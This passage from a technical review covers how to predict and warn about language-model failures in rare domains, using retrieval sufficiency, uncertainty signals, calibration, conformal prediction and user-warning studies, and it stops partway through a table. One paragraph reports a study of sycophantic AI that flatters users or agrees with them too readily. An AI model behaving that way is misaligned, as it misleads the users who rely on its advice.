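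One example shows why a passage's closeness to the question is a weak signal. When asked who had won the most MVP awards in the NBA, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar from memory. The search then found a passage about a player who had won the award a record six times, but it didn't name him. When that passage was added to the prompt, the model got the answer wrong.

### Whether the text is enough

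Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a text sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. Two of them give an example in a later article, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), using the question of which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A text that explains broken links and mistyped addresses is highly relevant but insufficient, while one that places the room at CERN is sufficient. The story may be only a legend, but the definition requires only a plausible answer, so a forecaster can apply it without knowing the correct one.

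People labelled 115 deliberately difficult pairs of questions and texts, 63 as sufficient and 52 as insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, agreed with them 93% of the time. The researchers also had several models answer the questions. All are now old:

| Model | Text | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 10% | 50% | 40% |
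| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 83% | 5% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 10% | 54% | 37% |

These figures imply that the human label alone would predict whether the user gets a correct answer with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.88 for the three models. For predicting a wrong answer, the AUROC is 0.78 for Claude, 0.67 for Gemini and only 0.53 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o usually abstained when the text was insufficient, so its wrong answers were about as common with insufficient text as with sufficient text.

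Insufficient text can also make a model less cautious. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller model, answered 10% of questions incorrectly when given no text and 66% when given insufficient text.

On larger sets of ordinary questions, the leading models were still right 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. Some questions had only two possible answers, and for others the model could fill the gap from memory. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to predict wrong answers. For a given share of questions answered, adding the label raised accuracy by up to 10% over confidence alone. It made no difference for Gemma on the hardest set, where most answers were wrong.

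### When a search returns irrelevant text

Suppose someone asks for the deadline to appeal a decision of a small county court. The court allows 21 days, but its rules exist only on paper. The search returns five passages about appeals in other courts. Their closeness scores are between 0.81 and 0.88 out of 1 because they share nearly all the words in the request. Three of them give a deadline of 30 days.

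A forecaster who counts these documents or looks at their scores will expect a correct answer, but one who reads them will notice that none mentions this court and rate the text insufficient. The model may well answer "30 days". Rare domains that closely resemble common ones are especially prone to this problem, because there is always plenty of text about the common domain.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) took 557 questions and, for each one, removed every passage that could answer it from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The search tool still returned its best matches. All the agents tested gave many wrong answers, and 65% of those answers contained a phrase copied from an irrelevant passage. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never abstained. It answered about 41% of the questions correctly from memory and about half incorrectly, although the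 automatic scoring probably counted some correct answers as wrong.

Two automatic methods of detecting the missing passages were also tested. With Qwen3-8B searching, a classifier that used only the search scores caught 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. It was tuned to wrongly flag about 5% of answerable questions. A language model that read the passages caught 61% and 71%, but wrongly flagged 28% and 34% of the answerable ones.

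A model can do worse with irrelevant text than with no text. When *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed the supporting documents from an index, every model tested did worse with the search tool than without it.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to change a date in her company's billing format, and a web search for the date field's name finds nothing. This may be because hardly anyone has written about the format. But the company may instead have hundreds of pages about it on a private server that the search can't reach, or the format may be public and its manual may call the field something else.

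These explanations have different implications for the forecast. The model has probably seen little about a rare or private format, but it may know a public one well. Here are some invented figures for 100 requests that return nothing:

| Reason for the empty result | Requests | Model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Poor query | 40 | 4 |
| Private topic | 40 | 24 |
| Rare domain | 20 | 14 |

The model fails 42 of the 100, so the forecast after one empty search is 42%. A second search with different words might find documents for 30 of the 40 requests that had a poor query. If the model fails three of those 30, it fails 39 of the remaining 70, so the forecast after two empty searches is 56%. A search of the company's own server would then separate most of the private topics from the rare ones, and might also find the manual.

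*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that searches again in this way. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergic reactions, and the first search finds nothing about allergies. One part of the system detects what is missing and suggests searching for "rashes", which finds the record.

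An empty result can also come from a technical fault, because a database that times out may look like one with no matching records. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore recommends recording whether a search failed to run or ran and found nothing. Even a successful search that finds nothing is good evidence only if the index covers the subject well.

A model doesn't need a matching document for every request, so an empty search result is a better warning for a question of fact than for a familiar procedure with new numbers, such as converting 73 decades to years.

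An empty search result also predicts different behavior in different models. When Chandradevan and colleagues had the search tool report that it had found no reliable results, the average abstention rate of two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24% to 84%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 continued to answer from memory. On one set of questions about subjects on Wikipedia, Opus 5.5 answered 46% correctly and 46% incorrectly. Its memory would probably be less reliable in a rare domain.

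### Scores on similar tasks

A forecaster can also search the model's past test results for items similar to the new request. She converts the request and all the test items into embeddings, finds the nearest items and checks the model's results on them. If it failed three of the nearest five, she forecasts a 60% chance of failure. This method needs no trained predictor, unlike the assessors based on ratings of a task's demands.

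Forecasting from the failures a search finds can work quite well when the test items cover the subject. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looked for prompts that a model passes at first but fails when tested more thoroughly. Choosing the prompts most similar to known failures found them at 2.4 times the average rate for a Qwen model and 1.7 times for a Gemma model. More complex predictors reached 2.5 times for Qwen and 2.1 times for Gemma.

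Difficulty may explain much of this similarity. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) examined the results of 66 models on four benchmarks. The correlation between how close two prompts were and how similarly models behaved on them ranged from −0.05 to 0.33 after adjusting for each prompt's difficulty. This fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing close variants of it.

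In a rare domain, the nearest tested item may be misleading. A request to add two integers in Brainfuck is worded almost the same as a request to add them in Python, and a top model does the Python task perfectly. The forecaster should check whether the nearest items use the same language or format, and rely less on their results if they don't.

If there are no suitable test items, published results may help. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) has a language model predict a benchmark score from a description of the task, and in one version the model first searches for papers with related findings. The forecast covers the whole benchmark, so it can't show which requests will fail.

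### Missing facts and missing procedures

Retrieval works best when the model lacks only a fact. One sentence from the county court's rules would correct the model's answer about the appeal deadline, however rare the court is in the training data. The 2026 system that Rashtchian and Juan describe answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly, many of which required several facts from different documents. But its index contained the documents with the answers, and for a rare domain it may not.

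There is little direct evidence on rare domains, because most of these experiments used Wikipedia or general-knowledge questions. Rashtchian and Juan also report better reasoning on specialised private datasets, but give no figures.

The closest test of missing procedures is *EsoLang-Bench*, which uses obscure programming languages. Every prompt included the language's documentation, but the best score was still only 11%. A Brainfuck manual explains what each command does, but the model still has to combine thousands of commands without a mistake. By Joren and colleagues' definition, such a manual could count as sufficient because it contains all the information needed to write the program, so a sufficiency check could wrongly predict success.

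A search that finds working code may help more than one that finds a manual. The helper code in Sharma and colleagues' agent study greatly improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in Brainfuck but hardly helped Claude Haiku 4.5, so the benefit also depends on whether the model can apply the code.

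## Turning signals into a warning threshold

A user might ask for a program in Brainfuck, a language with few code repositories. The task's difficulty rating might be moderate and the model's stated confidence high, and a search might have found the complete manual. To act on these mixed signals, an assistant has to combine them into one probability of error and decide whether it is high enough to warn the user, check the answer or decline to give one.

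### Ten thousand requests

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests, 200 of them in rare domains. It fails 40% of those 200 and 3% of the other 9,800, which makes 80 failures in rare domains and 294 elsewhere, or 374 in all. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

A forecaster who knows only the overall failure rate gives every answer a confidence of 96.26%. Her expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but only 60% of the answers in rare domains are right, so she is 36 percentage points too confident there.

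Another forecaster knows only which requests are in rare domains, and warns about those. Her warnings are right 40% of the time, but she catches only 80 of the 374 failures. The common domains have a low failure rate but 49 times as many requests, so most failures happen there.

Models can also fail often on popular subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) grouped questions by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects. About 95% of answers were wrong for the least popular subjects, and 48% were wrong for the most popular.

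### Combining two signals

Suppose the forecaster also has the model answer each request ten times and notes whether the answers differ in meaning. Suppose they differ for 70% of the requests the model fails and 10% of those it gets right. By Bayes' rule, answers that differ multiply the odds of failure by 70 ÷ 10 = 7, and answers that agree multiply them by 30 ÷ 90 = ⅓.

| Domain | Ten answers | Requests | Failures | Probability of error |
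|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Scatter | 68 | 56 | 82% |
| Rare | Agree | 132 | 24 | 18% |
| Common | Scatter | 1,156 | 206 | 18% |
| Common | Agree | 8,644 | 88 | 1% |

The same signal implies a different chance of failure in different domains because their base failure rates differ. Ten matching answers to a question in a rare domain are as likely to be wrong as ten conflicting answers in a common one.

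The failure rate in the training data matters for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues trained their classifiers on sets in which half the answers were wrong. A forecaster who learned from such a set would give scattered answers an 88% chance of error, but among these 10,000 requests the true figure is 21%. Her ranking of the requests would stay the same, but she would have to correct her probabilities for the real failure rate.

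With more signals, forecasters often use logistic regression:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Here p is the probability of error, each s is a signal, and a program chooses the weights w to fit a set of graded answers. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so scattered answers would add ln 7, or about 1.95. Multiplying the odds by every signal's full factor would count some evidence twice, because signals such as word probabilities and scattered answers overlap. Logistic regression allows for this by giving overlapping signals smaller weights.

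But it normally gives each signal the same weight in every domain, which could be wrong for rare ones. A model that confuses a rare task with a common one may give the same wrong answer every time. If only 30% of the failures in rare domains produced scattered answers, the risk when all ten answers agreed would be 34%, not 18%. An extra term for rare requests with scattered answers could account for this, but only if the forecaster had enough graded answers from rare domains to estimate it.

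### Signals compared on the same questions

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compares semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary, with a probe that reads the model's internal activity, using four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On trivia questions, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama (0.884 against 0.813) but a lower one for Qwen (0.844 against 0.888). Qwen often repeated the same wrong answer, which made its semantic entropy zero, but the probe still gave many of those answers high risk scores. A logistic regression on both signals generally did better than entropy alone, although it didn't reliably improve on semantic entropy for the hardest set of medical questions.

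*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) combined 19 uncertainty scores for two older models, using 100 graded examples to put the scores on a common scale. Its performance measure is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting all the wrong ones first. For GPT-4o-mini on trivia, the best single score reached 0.77 and a plain average of all 19 reached 0.83. A decision tree trained on the same 100 examples reached only 0.47, probably because it needs more data. A forecaster with few graded answers from a rare domain may therefore do better with a simple average than with a more flexible method.

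Combining signals does not always help much. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) combined four signals and reached an AUROC of 0.878, while its best kind of signal alone reached 0.834 to 0.884 on a set of mathematics problems, depending on the model.

Neither Phillips and colleagues nor Bakman and colleagues tested rare domains separately. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*. They trained small models to pick out the names of people, organisations and places in company filings, then tested them on filings, financial news and general tweets. Tweets are not rare, but they were unlike anything in the training set. The average probability of the whole output was the best signal on filings, but its AUROC fell from 0.839 there to 0.626 on tweets. The AUROC for the probability of the names alone fell less, from 0.801 to 0.721.

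Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the fixed format of the models' answers. The models' confidence in the brackets and labels was nearly total whatever the text, which hid their uncertainty about the names. The same could happen with a rare file format, so a forecaster should measure confidence on the parts of an answer that depend on unfamiliar knowledge.

*Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found a similar weakness in probes and assessors. Their improvements in calibration did not consistently carry over to code and factual questions.

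### From a probability to a decision

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed failure. If the probability of error is p, staying silent has an expected cost of pM and warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Warning is therefore cheaper when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm wastes 5 minutes and a missed failure wastes 45. The threshold is 5 ÷ 50 = 10%, so the assistant should warn on every group in the earlier table except common requests whose answers agree. Here is how that policy compares with some others:

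| Warn on | Warnings | Share that are right | Failures caught | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 0 | 281 |
| Rare domains | 200 | 40% | 80 | 231 |
| Scattered answers | 1,224 | 21% | 262 | 164 |
| Either | 1,356 | 21% | 286 | 155 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 4% | 374 | 802 |

Once the assistant warns when its answers are scattered, adding rarity as a second signal saves only another nine hours, because rare domains make up 2% of requests. But without the rarity signal, the assistant would miss 24 of the 80 failures in those domains.

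The number of warnings can be very sensitive to estimates of wasted time. If a missed failure wasted only 20 minutes, the threshold would be 20%, and the two groups with an 18% risk would fall below it. The assistant would give 68 warnings instead of 1,356. The calculation also assumes that everyone who sees a warning checks the answer and finds any error, which real users may not do.

Sometimes a check costs the same whether the answer is right or wrong. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) considers a help desk that either routes each support ticket to a team automatically or has a person route it. Correct automatic routing costs 0, routing by a person costs 1 and wrong automatic routing costs 5. Automatic routing is then worthwhile only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

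That threshold works only if the probabilities are calibrated. When the researchers tried several thresholds on graded tickets with a conventional text classifier, 60% gave the lowest cost. The classifier must have been right more than 80% of the time on tickets where its confidence was between 60% and 80%, so it was underconfident. A forecaster with enough graded answers can test thresholds in the same way and choose the best one without assuming the probabilities are calibrated.

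An assistant that can also request a human check or abstain needs more than one threshold. Suppose a user who trusts a wrong answer loses 60 minutes. A warning takes her a minute to consider and halves the expected loss. A human checker takes 5 minutes, plus 10 more to correct a wrong answer. If the assistant abstains, the user spends 12 minutes getting the answer from an expert.

| Action | Expected cost in minutes | Cheapest when p is |
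|---|---|---|
| Answer | 60p | below 3% |
| Warn | 1 + 30p | 3% to 20% |
| Check | 5 + 10p | 20% to 70% |
| Abstain | 12 | above 70% |

Using both signals, the assistant would answer normally when a request is common and the ten answers agree, abstain when a request is rare and the answers vary widely, and add a warning otherwise. A forecaster who knew only that a domain was rare would estimate the risk at 40% and send all 200 rare requests to the checker. A forecaster who knew only the average risk of 3.7% would add a warning to all 10,000 requests.

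The table assumes the checker never makes mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a method called learning to defer, which includes the expert's error rate in the calculation. This matters in rare domains, where a good expert may be hard to find.

### When some errors are worse than others

The harm from a missed failure also varies. If an invented appeal deadline would make someone lose 10 hours and a false alarm takes 5 minutes, the threshold falls from 10% to 0.8%. Even a common request whose ten answers agree would then need a warning, because its risk is 1%.

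*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored answers from 21 open models to 10,000 questions by severity of error, from 0 for a correct answer to 4 for a confident fabrication. In 85 of the 210 pairs of models, the error rates were within five points of each other but the proportions of severe errors were clearly different. In a sample that people classified, 71% of the mildest errors were failures to recall a fact correctly. None of the mildest errors were fabrications, compared with 39% of the most severe.

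Wang tried to estimate how many severe errors a model will make from its small mistakes on easy questions, but the estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for only 4 of the 21 models. Several of the study's other planned checks also failed, and when AI judges scored severity instead of people, the number of pairs that clearly differed fell from 85 to 31.

### Answering only when the risk is low

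In selective prediction, a system answers only when its estimated risk is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of requests it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold usually reduces both. The idea is much older than language models. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits a 1957 paper by Chow with exploring the trade-off between errors and rejections.

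Phillips and colleagues start with a target error rate, then choose the highest threshold that keeps the error rate among answered questions in a calibration set at or below that target. The target applies to the average over all answers, and new requests have to resemble the calibration set. Even then, the error rate on new questions can miss the target. With an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model on biomedical questions, thresholds based on entropy alone left the error rate well above strict targets. Adding the probe brought it much closer to them.

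In the running example, suppose the target is a 2% error rate and the assistant answers whenever its ten answers agree. It answers 88% of requests and gets 1.3% of those wrong, which meets the target. But 132 of the requests it answers are in rare domains, and it gets 18% of those wrong.

Thresholds can also fail when requests differ from those used to set them. Bakman and colleagues chose thresholds meant to catch a given share of a model's errors on trivia questions. With Llama-3-8B's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true, the share caught differed from the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the threshold was set on other trivia questions, and 25.5 points when it was set on school mathematics problems. Semantic entropy was much more stable, with differences of 3.5 and 7.3 points.

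No threshold will help much if a model fails nearly everything in a domain. Zheng and colleagues' smaller language model made an error in 34% of sentences from company filings, but in under 2% of the 40% of sentences it was most confident about. On tweets, it made an error in about 95% of sentences, and no signal was useful for finding a group it got right.

### Calibration within subgroups

A forecaster can require calibration in each group of requests as well as overall, so that overconfidence in one group can't cancel out underconfidence in another. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a forecaster who is overconfident about references for mathematical theorems but underconfident about US state capitals.

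Multicalibration requires calibration in every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, use this definition:

average squared gap in group g ≤ α ÷ μ(g)

The gap is the difference between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, μ(g) is the group's share of all requests, and α sets how strict the requirement is. Dividing by μ(g) makes the requirement looser for smaller groups. In the running example, the forecaster who gives every answer 96.26% confidence has a squared gap of 0.36², or about 0.13, in rare domains. With α = 0.01, the limit for a group with 2% of requests is 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5, so she passes easily. To limit the gap in rare domains to 10 percentage points, α would have to be 0.0002.

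The usual method starts with any confidence score. A program finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest squared gap between confidence and observed accuracy, weighted by that combination's share of requests. It replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, then repeats until every group meets the limit. In the example, it would first lower the confidence in rare domains from 96% to 60%.

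Fedorova and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-8B on several sets of questions, including PopQA, Mallen and colleagues' set of questions about popular and obscure subjects. After a single correction for all questions, the worst topic had an average squared gap of 0.436, equivalent to about 66 points. Correcting by topic reduced it to 0.090, still equivalent to 30 points. They left out three of the 37 topics because each made up less than 1% of the calibration sample, so the results don't cover the rarest topics.

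They also grouped answers by features of the model's written reasoning, such as whether it seriously considered two different answers. In one set of computer security questions with a stated confidence of 70% to 80%, accuracy was 75%, so the forecasts looked well calibrated. But accuracy was 50% when the model had considered several plausible answers and 91% when it had not.

Such features occur in every subject, so a forecaster can learn about them from common domains. On PopQA, a correction based on reasoning alone, without topic labels, lowered the worst topic's squared gap from 0.436 to 0.192. This could help in a rare domain with few graded answers, provided the model reasons similarly there.

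In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) look for badly calibrated groups of questions without choosing the groups in advance. Their program learns to place questions with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the errors in each neighbourhood. They tested 12 models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst region was at least six points higher than overall, but that region contained 41% of the questions on average. The method penalises very small neighbourhoods to avoid mistaking chance for a pattern, so it may overlook a small rare domain.

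Researchers have studied languages separately as one kind of rare domain. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) measured calibration in over 100 languages on about 100,000 test items. The paper hypothesized that training mostly on English makes the network's last layer a poor source of confidence for other languages, so it also tested earlier layers and chose layers separately for each language.

### Conformal prediction

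Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a probability. The method guarantees that the set contains the correct answer at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is, but a worse model will produce larger sets.

For multiple-choice questions, a forecaster could start with 99 graded questions and score each as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. She then takes the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.85, her answer set for each new question includes every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If the options have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, the set contains the first two. An assistant could warn the user whenever the set contains more than one answer.

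The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the graded questions and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all requests. In the running example, a 90% guarantee allows the sets to miss the correct answer in 1,000 of the 10,000 requests. They could miss it in all 200 rare requests and up to 800 others and still satisfy the guarantee.

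A forecaster can get a guarantee for a rare domain using only graded questions from that domain. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine questions, and a 99% guarantee at least 99. With fewer, the method has to include every possible answer.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, propose a method for domains where a forecaster has requests but no graded answers. They convert requests to embeddings, train a classifier to distinguish the new domain from the calibration data, and use it to give more weight to calibration questions that look more like the new domain. In the standard version of this approach, a request very unlike the calibration data can itself get so much weight that the prediction set has to include every possible answer, making it valid but useless. Lin and colleagues limit that weight. In tests on multiple-choice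 questions from many subjects, their sets contained the correct answer at a rate closer to the target than sets from ordinary conformal prediction did, especially when the subjects differed a lot.

However, this may not help with pairs such as Python and Brainfuck, where requests can look alike but have very different failure rates.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) handles changes in the mix of domains by using a classifier to estimate which domain each request belongs to. One version of its guarantee requires the classifier to be multicalibrated, which is hard to check for a domain with few examples.

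### How many tests a rare domain needs

All these methods need graded answers, so a developer has to know how many to collect. Suppose a model passes n independent tests in a domain without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Rates that make this probability less than 5% are implausible, so the highest plausible rate satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

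The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Thirty tests without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 10%, and 300 show that it is below 1%.

To show that the model's failure rate in a rare domain is no higher than its 3% rate elsewhere, the developer would need to see it pass 100 tests in a row. Even a model with a true failure rate of 1% would do this only 37% of the time. If the model fails once, the developer needs about 158 tests in total to support the same conclusion.

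Finding a serious problem takes far fewer tests. If the model fails 40% of requests in a domain, ten tests will reveal at least one failure 99% of the time. If it fails 12 of 30 tests, the true rate is probably between about 23% and 58%. That whole range is above the 10% threshold in the running example, so the assistant should warn.

Checking calibration takes more tests because the developer has to group the answers by confidence. Zheng and colleagues warn that expected calibration error (ECE) can be unstable with about 300 test sentences. If 300 answers are spread evenly over 15 confidence groups, each group has only 20. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, a group with a true accuracy of 60% would show an average gap of about 9 percentage points between confidence and measured accuracy by chance.

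Random sampling is an inefficient way to collect these tests. In the running example, a random sample of 500 requests would include only about ten from rare domains, and collecting 100 rare requests would take a sample of about 5,000. The developer can instead pick rare requests deliberately, as long as she gives them their true 2% weight when she calculates the overall failure rate. The 200 rare requests may also cover many different domains. If 100 passes were spread evenly over 20 file formats, each format would have only five, which is enough to rule out only failure rates above about 45% for that format.

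## How an assistant can warn its user

An assistant that has estimated its chance of failure still has to get the user to act on that estimate. Experiments suggest that users usually can't tell for themselves when a model is likely to fail, so they need a warning.

### Why users can't make the forecast themselves

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier", reported an experiment comparing management consultants who used GPT-4 with others who worked without it, 758 in all. GPT-4 helped on tasks within its abilities. But consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on a business problem that the researchers had designed to lie just outside those abilities. Many of them relied on the model when they shouldn't have, even though they were skilled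 and the kind of work was familiar.

People may misjudge a model because they assume its abilities go together as a person's do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this using 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. For most random pairs of questions, the estimate didn't change. When it did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict them with an AUROC of 0.81. For example, it predicted that seeing a model fail a chemistry question would change people's expectations about a question on metabolism.

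The models' abilities were less regular than people expected. Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality, which made people more confident that it would get another moral question right. It then failed to identify which of two characters had done something clearly wrong, the one who stabbed a man or the one who took away his son's games for skipping school.

A more capable model can therefore be less useful to its user. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who correctly judges what the first model can do asks it only arithmetic questions, and all its answers are right. If she assumes that the second model can do all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of questions of each of the three kinds, a third of its answers are wrong.

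The researchers also compared eight real models, using predictions of how likely people would think a model was to be right after seeing one answer. GPT-4's performance matched those beliefs best if people would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely than not to be right. If they required 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, although the scores were close (0.379 to 0.392). All eight models are now old, and regular users have seen far more than one answer. But someone asking about a rare domain may be doing so for the first time, and her experience with common subjects could mislead her.

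### What the wording of an answer conveys

Users would still be fairly safe if unreliable answers sounded unreliable. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 122 people read models' answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from word probabilities and didn't show to the readers. These are the AUROCs:

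| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about their own errors, but very little of it reached the readers. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

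In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure". They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than they are. People who rate replies during post-training tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has written an answer may also continue with whatever text best supports it.

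Calibration and AUROC both improved when the analysis was limited to ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. They usually chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

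Words are also an imprecise way to express a probability. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", though a model might well use the two phrases interchangeably. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". This was a simulated trivia task without real model answers, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary use.

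### When doubt improves people's answers

Expressing doubt is more useful when people can check other sources. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. In two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…").

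People who saw AI answers without hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%. Accuracy was 67.9% with impersonal hedges, but that increase over unhedged answers could be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers did best, at 74.2%, though this is weak evidence about better systems because the search engine was wrong so often.

The researchers had chosen at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges seem to have helped partly by making people more careful in general. In the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on hedged answers and 73.6% on unhedged ones, which is hardly different. Breaking the results down by whether the AI was right shows where the hedges helped:

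| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answer, in the group with no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Unhedged answer, in the first-person group | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Hedged answer, in the first-person group | 89.2% | 52.0% |

A first-person hedge cost 3.0 points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained 8.4 points when it was wrong. If p is the probability of error, hedging therefore improves accuracy when:

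8.4p > 3.0(1 − p), or p > 26%

For impersonal hedges, the loss was 11.7 points and the gain 15.2, so the threshold is about 43%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and they give every mistake equal weight. But they show why too much hedging does harm. If a model were wrong only 2% of the time, putting a first-person hedge on every answer would lower users' accuracy by almost 3 points.

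Giving no answer can be better than giving a hedged one. By the same calculation, withholding the answer improves accuracy when the chance of error is above about 47%. However, 93% of the answers from people without the AI drew on their own web searches. In a rare domain, the web may have nothing useful, so an assistant that withholds its answer should tell the user where else to look.

Participants were also less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person. They rated their willingness at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges. Most thought the system hedged because it couldn't answer the question well. A few thought it was trying to sound human or avoid liability, and those users would have less reason to check its answer.

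### Disclaimers and notices about a domain

The most common warning is a permanent line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this line with more detailed warnings in an experiment with 500 US adults. One group saw only the disclaimer. The other four read cards about either the general risks of language models or their risks in health, and two of these groups also read cards explaining why models make such errors. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

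The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Explaining the causes of errors had no clear effect. The cards also did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, with confidence averaging 3.97 with the disclaimer alone and 3.85 with the cards. After reading the cards, people were more inclined to use ordinary web search for medical questions but still preferred a chatbot for emotional companionship.

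The experiment measured attitudes and didn't test whether anyone caught a mistake. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels can change how people see a sycophantic AI, one that flatters users or agrees with them too readily, without making its advice any less persuasive. The labels that did this described sycophancy and its effects. A label that only disclosed that the adviser was an AI had no effect. The paper suggests that a detailed label may give users a false sense of understanding the system. It isn't known whether labels about factual errors have the same weakness.

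*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that a repeated disclaimer could fail because users stop noticing it, or because they take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Even users who read it every time would not learn which answers to check.

### Five designs compared

An assistant can warn its user in at least five ways:

| Warning | Signal it needs | What the user can do | How it fails |
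|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | None | Be more careful with every answer | Users ignore it, and it doesn't distinguish good answers from bad |
| Notice about the domain | The domain of the request and the model's failure rate there | Check answers in that domain, or avoid the model for it | It covers many correct answers and misses failures elsewhere |
| Confidence attached to one claim | Calibrated confidence, or a comparison of several answers | Check the doubtful claim first | A model that makes the same error every time looks certain |
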